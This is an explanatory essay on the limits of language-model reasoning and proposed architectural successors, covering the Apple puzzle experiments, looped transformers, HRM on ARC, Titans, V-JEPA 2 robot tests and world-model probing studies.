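The best-known experiment on long solutions is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of n discs must be moved from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing any disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. Checker Jumping swaps two rows of pieces, and Blocks World rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with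 someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and compared DeepSeek-R1 to the conventional model DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move.

Conventional models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and every model's accuracy fell to zero on large ones. The reasoning models' chains of thought got longer as the puzzles grew, then shorter near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how reasoning models scale.

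A constant error rate per move can cause a sudden collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solved six discs 90% of the time would solve eight discs 65% of the time, ten discs 18% and twelve 0.1%.

But a constant error rate doesn't fit the detailed results. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs, but its first error came before move 50 with twelve. It solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time, yet it failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and typically went wrong around the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them in training. If so, the River Crossing failures have more to do with the training data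 than with the length of the solution.

### The replies, and what was left of the result

Lawsen (2025) made three main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. First, the River Crossing test included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Second, the longer Hanoi solutions exceeded the output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, twelve discs take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen take about 82,000. Third, some models cut their answers short on purpose. In one user's replication, a model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

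Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, instead of asking for the 32,767 moves. The models nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve discs and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The main result didn't depend on these puzzles, because models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, and most failed at the Tower of Hanoi before nine discs, which Lawsen concedes is well short of the token limit. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. An illegal move that early can't be explained simply by the model shortening its answer to save space.

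Two of Apple's further arguments are weaker. The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes randomness, and its accuracy still collapsed. This rules out unlucky sampling, but the model could still choose a wrong move, so errors may still have accumulated. The researchers also put a solution algorithm in the prompt and found no improvement on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. But the Checker Jumping algorithm was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to explore the dead ends itself. The Hanoi result is better evidence that the models had trouble carrying out a procedure they were given.

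Lawsen's program test can't settle that question, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model can reproduce the textbook program without being able to follow it for 255 moves. The test does show that the failure had little practical importance for this puzzle, since a computer can run the program.

### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested execution on its own, using a task that required no planning or recall from training. The prompt contained a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

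Without a chain of thought, nearly all the models got the first turn right. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant error rate.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. With a perfect history, models with more than 200 billion weights were almost always right at turn 100, so the length of the text alone barely hurt their accuracy. But they still made more mistakes when the history contained mistakes. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and it means LeCun's formula overestimates how well such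 models do. A plausible cause is next-token prediction itself, because a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

The Qwen3 models did not have this weakness with thinking switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer rather than a likely continuation. Or they may have benefited from working out each turn afresh, since their earlier chains of thought were no longer in the prompt. Deleting the history also helped conventional models, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

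Reasoning models could also do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could complete up to 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. But addition is easier than a series of moves that each depend on the last, because a model can add numbers in groups instead of one at a time.

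### Several unrelated problems in one answer

Earlier work in an answer can make a model do worse on the next problem, even if that problem doesn't depend on it. In their second experiment, Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated AIME problems in one answer and scored only the last. All five open-weight models, which had from 7 to 120 billion weights, did worse on the last problem than when they were given it alone. The commercial models, which the researchers tested only with one problem and with four, were less affected.

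A wrong answer to the first problem can't make the fourth one harder, so this isn't the accumulation of errors LeCun described. Golikov and colleagues blame attention. In three of the open models, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers went to earlier problems while the model was solving the last one. They see this as a structural fault and want future architectures to clear away finished work within a chain of thought.

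The measurement shows that the models attended to irrelevant text, but not that this caused the errors. Models may also do less reasoning on each problem when they have four to solve, and some answers counted as failures because they hit the 128,000-token limit. Deleting the earlier solutions before the model starts on the last problem would directly test whether the irrelevant text causes the errors. The commercial models' results suggest that developers can largely work around the fault even if it is structural.

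### More effort on larger puzzles

More reasoning effort can greatly improve a model's results on newer puzzle tests. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds, including Sudoku. When GPT-5.2 had to give the whole solution at once, it solved 0.3% with no reasoning, 9.3% at medium effort and 27.0% at the highest setting. At the highest setting, 35% of requests failed before returning an answer, apparently because of a time limit on the server. About 42% of the answers it did return were right.

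Waugh also let models make a few moves at a time and ask a program which rules they had broken. On the same 84 puzzles, this raised GPT-5.2's score at the highest effort from 20.2% to 56.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking rose only from 28.6% to 33.3%. Some of GPT-5.2's gain may have come from splitting one very long request into shorter ones that were less likely to time out. Each score comes from a single run, and there are no human scores for comparison.

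For 49% of the puzzles, no model found a solution by either method. The number of moves explained only about 9% of the variation in how often models solved a puzzle. The compressibility of the move list, measured with a standard compression program, explained 39%. Long solutions that repeat a pattern can be easier than short ones that need a new idea at every move, so a single error rate per step poorly describes what makes these puzzles hard.

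Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty. The table shows the percentage correct and the average number of tokens for two of the models.

| Difficulty | GPT-5 correct | GPT-5 tokens | Kimi K2 correct | Kimi K2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 83.8 | 4,154 | 77.1 | 10,602 |
| Easy for people | 69.5 | 10,180 | 56.2 | 29,714 |
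| Normal for people | 58.1 | 17,274 | 41.0 | 43,751 |
| Hard for people | 5.7 | 19,862 | 1.0 | 61,307 |

Accuracy collapsed much as it had in Apple's experiment, but all four models kept writing more as the puzzles got harder. The drop in effort that Shojaee and colleagues found may therefore have been specific to particular models rather than a general limit. Among the chains of thought that Berdoz and colleagues analysed, checking made up a larger share of the steps in longer chains.

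### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reported a complete solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A system called MAKER gave each move to a separate agent and put the candidate answers to a vote. It was enough to accept the first answer that received a set number of votes.

Voting works because it reduces the error rate much faster than it increases the amount of computation. Suppose each vote is right 99.9% of the time and an answer needs three votes to win. If the votes are independent, the wrong answer wins only about once in 100 million steps, even if all the wrong votes agree. The whole solution then has about a 99% chance of being perfect. Without voting, the same model would have an even chance of making a mistake within the first 700 steps. A model that was right only 99% of the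 time could be nearly as reliable if an answer needed five votes to win.

The weakness of voting is that the votes may not be independent. If a model tends to make the same mistake on a particular step, more votes only confirm it, as with GPT-4o's usual wrong answer to the Alice riddle. A few of MAKER's steps took noticeably more rounds than the rest, and the system flags suspect answers to limit such shared errors.

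The Tower of Hanoi also suits this method unusually well. A simple rule gives the next move from the current position and the previous move, so an agent needs almost no history and has no earlier mistakes to imitate. The experiment shows that language models can take part in a very long error-free computation, but it provides little evidence about problems that nobody knows how to divide into such steps.

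### Is the repair in the model or around it?

Models can clearly limit some of this error buildup themselves. Thinking removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models, and GPT-5 completed thousands of additions in one turn without outside help. Both results came from changes in training and in the use of written steps, while the transformer stayed in place. They weaken LeCun's argument for abandoning language models, because that argument depends on models being unable to recover from their errors.

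The million-move solution and GPT-5.2's best puzzle scores relied on ordinary programs that counted votes or checked rules for the model. Marcus could fairly claim these as successes for hybrid systems, since exact symbolic code did what the network did unreliably. Someone who sees language models as a starting point could reply that every move still came from the network, and that adding software to a model is much easier than inventing a replacement.

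The better description depends partly on who designs the procedure. The researchers divided the Tower of Hanoi into single moves, and the puzzle checker already contained the rules. Software tests provide similar checks, but an error at step 12 of a business plan or legal strategy may be impossible to detect until much later. If models could work out for themselves how to divide an unfamiliar task and check each part, it would matter little that the checks ran outside the network. But if people had to design a procedure for every kind of task, the system would be reliable only where they had already done so.

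## Changes to the architecture and what they have fixed

Researchers have added programs that count votes or check rules, but they have also changed the network itself. The history of those changes is the best general argument for calling today's models a starting point. Critics have repeatedly named a limit that a new design then removed. If this continues, new designs will probably remove the limits that critics name now.

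Marcus's 1998 network could not copy the last digit because each digit had its own weights, and sharing weights across positions fixed this. An LSTM has to store everything it has read in a memory of fixed size, whereas attention lets a transformer look back at any earlier token. A single pass through a transformer has a fixed depth, but writing out intermediate steps lets the model do more sequential computation than one pass allows.

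But a list of limits that have been overcome leaves out those that remain, such as the bias towards probable answers that McCoy and colleagues still found in o1. The last example on that list also wasn't a change of architecture, since reasoning models write their steps with the same kind of network. To test the argument, we therefore need to check how much past progress came from architecture and what each recent change has fixed in a controlled comparison.

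### Where past gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much computation each improvement saves in pre-training. If an old method needs 100 units of computation to reach a given loss and a new one needs 20, the gain is fivefold.

The researchers trained small transformers, with at most 29 million weights, and replaced components with their 2017 versions. Most single changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the modern and early transformers improved with extra computation at nearly the same rate. The LSTM fell further behind as training runs grew. It needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The table shows what these trends imply for a training budget typical of notable models in 2023.

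| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

Because the gains multiply, each change's share of the credit is fairly measured using logarithms. The transformer's share is ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 72%. That figure depends on a long extrapolation from very small models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed published models instead of training new ones, put the transformer's share at about 20%.

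If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, the record supports the critics as much as the defenders. The one big architectural gain came from replacing the previous design, and refinements to its successor up to 2023 saved little computation. The researchers suggest that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new architectures.

Better data may matter more than either. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Patel and Han combined typical public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The runs were small and scored on fairly easy questions. Patel and Han also point out that many model changes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which small runs can't measure.

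Neither experiment covers reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, but made answers more expensive. Little of that gain may come from architecture. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, so its advantage over V3 on medium-sized puzzles in Apple's experiment came from training and longer answers.

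### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends each token's list of numbers through the same layers several times before it predicts the next token. This lets it do more steps of computation in a row without storing more weights or generating intermediate text.

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a language model with eight layers. Two process the input, four form a block that repeats, and two produce the output. With 32 repetitions, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The block receives the original input on every repetition, which helps it settle on a stable result. Training used a random number of repetitions so that users could later choose how many to run.

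The model has 3.5 billion weights and was trained on about 800 billion tokens. The researchers also trained a twin that used the block only once. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved about 9% of the GSM8K word problems and the twin about 2%. Geiping and colleagues say that looping helped most on harder tasks, but their other scores don't show this clearly. The looped model gained 2 points on a set of difficult science questions and 7 on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts.

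The twin also used far less computation. Training the looped model took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights would have. The comparison shows that a model can benefit from extra loops, but not that loops are better than extra layers.

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test on a small scale. They trained networks to work out expressions such as (a × b) + c, keep only the remainder after division by 23, and answer without writing any steps. Using three layers four times takes about as much calculation as using twelve layers once. For each of three training runs, the table gives the percentage of the longest expressions that the networks answered correctly.

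| Network | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, used once | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 12 layers, used once | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 6 layers, used twice | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 3 layers, used four times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |

The three-layer network's gain at 24 operations is the best evidence that looping itself helps, because it used the same data and computation as the twelve-layer network. The six-layer version shows that looping doesn't always help. In another experiment, looping didn't increase memory capacity, as looped and ordinary networks both stored about 2 bits of facts per weight.

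The same team trained two full language models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. Each runs its layers four times. The version with 1.4 billion weights scored 78.9% on GSM8K, compared with 72.9% for Qwen3-4B, which has nearly three times as many weights and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Ouro scored 67.4% and Qwen3-4B 73.2%, which fits the finding that loops don't help a model store more facts. But the two models differ in their training data, and *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) notes that there is no public version of Ouro without loops to compare it with. Four passes through 1.4 billion weights also take about as much calculation as one pass through 5.6 billion, so looping saves memory but not calculation.

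### What looping has not fixed

Running Ouro's 24 layers four times makes 96 layers, which is still a fixed number, so the proof that a single pass stays within TC⁰ still applies. A looped model could exceed that limit only by running more loops on longer inputs. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) tested this on state tracking, such as following a ball under cups as they are swapped. Looped models handled longer sequences than they had trained on, while larger transformers of fixed depth gained much less. But the benefit depended on how the researchers represented the operations, and accuracy still approached chance on much longer sequences.

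Looped language models have trouble using more loops than they were trained with. The 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning version of Ouro solved 65% of the AIME 2024 problems with the four loops used in training, and 39% with eight. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes such collapses as common. It reports that training models to approach a stable state, in which further loops change little, substantially reduced the decline on mathematics problems.

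A bigger obstacle may be the loss of compatibility with existing training methods, because a new architecture has to beat the transformer together with everything developers have built around it. When Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Ouro, performance did not improve significantly. Their software for generating practice answers quickly required every token to take the same path through the network, whereas Ouro can stop early on easy tokens. Using a fixed number of loops removed that conflict but still brought no gain, perhaps because small models that had already been trained so heavily had little left to learn.

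### A small network that seemed to reason in levels

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with just 27 million weights. Sapient tested it on the ARC puzzles, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. HRM has a part that updates slowly, meant for planning, and a part that updates quickly, meant for carrying out the plan. An outer loop then feeds the network's answer back in for another attempt. Sapient reported a score of 41% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test.

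ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed that HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which is impressive for such a small network, but it scored only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two-level design with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, even though HRM used more computation.

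The outer loop mattered much more. Accuracy rose by 13 points when the network could revise its answer once, and doubled between one pass and eight. Most of this benefit came from revising during training. When tested with a single pass, a network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass.

HRM also trained on the worked examples of the puzzles it would be tested on, though not on their final answers. It mostly learned a separate rule for each puzzle. When ARC Prize removed all the other training puzzles, its score fell only from 41% to 31%. Each puzzle had its own identification number, and HRM couldn't attempt a puzzle whose number it had never seen.

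The later Tiny Recursive Model dropped the two-network hierarchy and scored better. With about 7 million weights, it reached roughly 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, caution that the original results do not show how much of the performance came from the architecture and how much from extra computation at test time or from knowledge specific to the tasks.

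### A running memory that can reverse itself

The clearest fix is for telling odd counts from even ones, which transformers struggle to learn for strings of any length. Mamba and similar state-space layers keep a running memory of fixed size. At each token, Mamba multiplies the numbers in that memory by factors between 0 and 1, then adds new information. These factors can preserve or shrink a number, but they can't reverse its sign.

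If the factor may also be −1, it becomes easy to track whether the number of b's is even. The memory starts at 1 and changes sign at every b, so it is positive when the count is even. In 2024 Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues showed that such models can learn this task when negative factors are allowed.

The same idea can track the five cups. DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, multiplies its memory by the matrix

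I − βkkᵀ

where I leaves everything unchanged, k is a list of numbers computed from the current token, and β sets the strength of the update. If β = 2 and k = (1, 0, −1, 0, 0)/√2, the matrix exchanges positions 1 and 3 and leaves the other three alone. That is the first cup swap. DeltaNet's original design kept β between 0 and 1, which ruled this out, so a change to the permitted range of one number removed the limit.

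Older recurrent networks could track states too, but *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* points out that inefficient training has limited their use. Linear updates largely avoid this problem because a computer can combine the matrices in groups instead of processing tokens one at a time.

But a fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long text, so designers often mix these layers with ordinary attention, which can look up an exact earlier word. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from 2025, uses linear attention in three of every four layers, mainly to reduce the computation needed for long texts.

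This case supports the argument for iteration, since researchers identified a precise fault and fixed it with a small change. But it has little bearing on the altered riddles, where models failed on problems that didn't need a long chain of updates.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

When a model writes a step, only the chosen token goes from the last layer back to the first. Geiping and colleagues' model has 65,536 possible tokens, so this choice carries at most 16 bits. The model represents each token internally with 5,280 numbers, or about 84,000 bits at 16 bits each, so most of what the last layer has computed never gets back to the first.

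In a method called Coconut, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, the model uses the output of its last layer as its next input, without choosing a word. Looped models do something similar within a single prediction. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) argues that looped models can simulate a chain of thought and may be more powerful than one, because each loop can produce several "latent thoughts" at once.

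*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) explains that written reasoning takes up more of the model's text window as it gets longer, while repeated layers take up none. But written steps let a model look back at an earlier result and let a program or a person check it. They also work with the reinforcement learning that produced today's reasoning models. Vectors would have to make up for losing these advantages. They can carry more bits, but training won't necessarily fill those bits with anything useful.

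### Changing the weights after training

Hassabis and Sutskever both complain that models stop learning once developers release them. *Titans*, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google published at the end of 2024, puts a small network inside the model as a memory and keeps training it while the model reads. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, and the memory M takes a training step that reduces the error

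‖M(k) − v‖²

Suppose the memory is a single weight of 0.2, the key is 1 and the value is 1. With a learning rate of 0.25, one step raises the weight to 0.6, which halves the gap to the right value. A second identical token raises it by only 0.2, to 0.8. Surprising information therefore changes the memory more than expected information. Old information is removed by gradual decay.

*Nested Learning*, a 2025 paper from the same group, extends the idea to models whose parts update at different rates, some with every token and others much more slowly. Both papers tested models far smaller than commercial ones. Remembering a long document is also easier than learning a job over several months, which requires a system to decide what to keep and to avoid overwriting older skills. Neither design yet contradicts Hassabis's remark that nobody has cracked continual learning.

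Developers can also update the weights of an ordinary model during a test. They train it briefly on the examples in a puzzle, along with rotated or recoloured copies, and then ask for the answer. According to ARC Prize, this method helped produce the top entries in its 2024 and 2025 competitions. This shows that the transformer doesn't require fixed weights, and that keeping them fixed is a choice about how to use a model. But these systems had clear examples to learn from, whereas a new employee often has to work out what the task is first.

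### Do small successes survive at scale?

Most of these results come from small models, and sceptics object that promising designs often fail at full size. Geiping and colleagues ran into this problem. Every method they tried for keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range worked on small models, but their first large run stalled because the network produced the same list of internal numbers for every token. In the second run, the model learned to make no use of its loops and did equally well with 1 or 32. The third worked after they made further changes to the layers and used a much lower learning rate. Zhu and colleagues started with eight loops and had to cut them to four when training became unstable.

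Even a stable design may not justify the computation it requires. *Solve the Loop* (2026) notes that looped models tend to need substantially more computation to train than comparable ordinary ones. More encouragingly, *Parcae* (2026) found a regular pattern in how best to use additional training computation when model size is fixed. With ten times as much computation, the best choice is about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as much data. But extra loops at test time brought diminishing gains.

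Small experiments can also make a good idea look worse than it is. The LSTM's disadvantage grew with scale, so a researcher who compared it with the transformer only on tiny models would have underestimated the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some designs might do worse than others at small scale but better at large scale. There is therefore reason to doubt small-model predictions of failure as well as success. Only large runs can show how a design performs at scale, and few organisations can afford them.

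### What the leading companies use

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the designs of their leading models. Google described Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, as a mixture-of-experts transformer, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, but left out most other details. Anyone can inspect the layers of an open-weight model, but outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 contains loops or a running memory. When a new version of a closed model passes a test that the old one failed, they also can't tell how much of the improvement came from the architecture.

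OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures. He was co-leading Google's Gemini project when he announced the move in June 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026). Nvidia hired the team of Ashish Vaswani, another co-author of the paper, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). These hires show that companies will pay a great deal to look for a better design, but they would do so even if the transformer could reach AGI, because a cheaper design would save them billions.

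In remarks quoted in Transformer, Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 the age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, and says the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". The transformer appeared in the first age of research, which fits his view. But reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became important during the age of scaling, so scaling did not stop developers from changing their training methods. Hassabis puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%, which leaves an equal chance that existing techniques will be enough with some further innovation.

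### When does a changed transformer become something else?

The argument for iteration cannot be refuted if any trained network counts as part of the same line of development, because even a complete replacement would then count as a success. But if every design change starts a new line, language models reach a dead end each time someone improves their design. Deciding what belongs to the same line requires a criterion that can be applied before we know which system wins.

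One practical test of whether a new architecture belongs to the same line as today's models is how much a developer could carry over from them, including the trained weights, the text data and the training methods. By this standard, Ouro clearly belongs. It uses standard transformer layers, predicts the next token and learns from ordinary text. Its larger version began with 24 trained layers, duplicated to make 48. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that looped blocks tend to organise their computation much as ordinary models do and repeat it with each loop. Qwen3-Next also belongs to this line, although most of its layers no longer use standard attention.

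HRM is a departure from current language models. An ordinary transformer could replace its core with little loss, but HRM learned no language, and a developer could reuse almost nothing from a model like GPT-5.4 to build it. *Titans* is an intermediate case, because its model still learns to predict text but also keeps learning during use.

By this criterion, if a looped or hybrid model trained on text eventually did what today's transformers can't, Marcus and others would have been right that the architecture had to change, but LeCun would have been wrong to expect that nothing built on a language model could do it.

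## Proposals to build on something other than language models

Symbolic hybrids, world models and learning from experience would all keep less of today's language models than a looped transformer does. Marcus's hybrids could still contain a language model. LeCun's world models keep the transformer but train it mainly on video. Sutton's proposal to learn from experience would drop almost all training on human examples.

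### Predicting the world in a compressed form

LeCun argues that text contains too little about the physical world. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told a summit in Paris in July 2026 that young children learn more about it just by looking around than the largest chatbots learn from everything written on the internet. In earlier talks he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes. Twenty trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each, come to slightly less. But bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, because most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before. Children born blind also learn how objects behave.

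Video contains much that nobody can predict, such as how each blade of grass will move as a ball rolls across a lawn. A model that has to predict every pixel spends effort on the grass. In 2022 LeCun proposed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compressed description of the scene instead. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a large version at Meta, with LeCun among the authors. The training program hides patches of a video. An encoder E turns the visible part x into lists of numbers, and a predictor P uses them to predict the lists for the hidden patches of the full video y. In simplified form, training minimises

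‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and target numbers. An encoder could cheat by producing the same numbers for every video, which would make the difference zero. To prevent this, the targets come from Ē, a copy of the encoder that changes only slowly, as a running average of E's past weights. The encoder can then keep the ball and drop the grass, since it gains nothing by describing details that the predictor can't anticipate.

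Both the encoder and the predictor are transformers, so LeCun's quarrel is with what language models learn to predict rather than with the architecture.

### A robot arm in an unfamiliar room

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effect of moving the robot's arm. A person sets a task by supplying a picture of the goal. The program samples hundreds of possible movements, predicts the result of each and looks for the one that ends closest to the goal. The arm makes that movement, and the program plans again from the new camera image.

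The researchers tested the system in two labs that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements. The table gives average success rates as percentages.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 robot version |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
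| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 |

These are strong results for so little robot data. Oddly, the arm did much better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, although the first task includes the second. The longer task came with pictures of intermediate goals, which may have helped.

A second comparison, with the video-generating model Cosmos, is more relevant to LeCun's argument. Cosmos had trained on 20 million hours of video, but it never managed to pick up and place either object. It took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. However, nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before, so a team that specialised in it might have got better results.

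The robot still needed a lot of help. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked, and the pick-and-place tasks required two intermediate pictures. The model's predictions also became less accurate when it had to build on earlier ones, which is the fault LeCun finds in language models.

Neither rival system in these tests was a language model of the kind LeCun calls a dead end. Assran and colleagues also connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, and on several tests the combination answered questions about videos better than other systems of about 8 billion weights. A JEPA may therefore supply a language model with vision rather than replace it.

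### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company had no product or research results of its own at the time. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned against expecting a product within three months, because the project "starts with fundamental research", according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In September 2026 the company still said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

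In the meantime, LeCun and his collaborators have published theory and simulations. One preprint from May 2026 proves that a newer version, LeJEPA, learns the true variables behind its input, such as an object's position and speed, if those variables follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and the data cover the possibilities evenly, among other conditions. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a test on a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the training data covered the joint angles evenly, the model recovered them with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.95. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. This is a problem for a programme that hopes to build useful robots, because working robots mostly produce data of this kind.

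A November preprint by Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku is about predicting what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. For example, if a boat drifts off course in an unknown current, where would it have ended up on another heading in the same current? Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) reports a proof that a world model trained only on what did happen can't answer this by itself, however large it is. The remedy is to correct the prediction using the observed outcome. In the simplest case, if the boat ended up 20 metres east of where the model expected it, the program can add those 20 metres to its prediction for the other heading. In four simulators, this raised R² from 0.38–0.46 to 0.86–0.96 without retraining.

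Other developers of world models don't share LeCun's objection to generating images. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a transformer that takes in text, images, video and 3D scenes and generates what comes next. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports that PAN 2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, predicts an internal state, as a JEPA does, but then reconstructs the video so that people can check the prediction against reality. So even if world models turn out to be necessary, developers may not have to abandon generative methods.

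### Othello boards and New York streets

Language models may already contain world models of a sort, because a model of the world helps to predict what people write about it. Sutton disagrees, saying that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Two experiments tested the idea in worlds small enough for researchers to know the truth about them.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello. As Transformer explains, the model was given neither the board nor the rules, yet nearly all the moves it proposed were legal. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network, which could usually read the contents of each square from the model's internal numbers. Since a probe can find information that a model never uses, they also altered those numbers to flip a disc. The model's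 predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which showed that it used its representation of the board to choose moves.

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on the turns of taxi journeys through Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed a possible turn, but the map the researchers reconstructed from the models' answers contained streets that don't exist and impossible flyovers. When the researchers forced a model trained on shortest routes to deviate from its chosen route at 1% of turns, the share of valid journeys fell from nearly all to about two-thirds.

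These results conflict less than they seem to. Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models, and found a coherent model of the board in one trained on random legal games but not in one trained on championship games. Taxi models trained on random wandering handled detours far better than those trained on efficient routes, and LeJEPA's simulated arm showed the same pattern. Next-token prediction can produce a usable world model, but data from skilled players or drivers leave out most of the situations that would show how the world works. Human text is probably more like the championship games, because people seldom write down the results of pointless actions.

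### Learning from consequences

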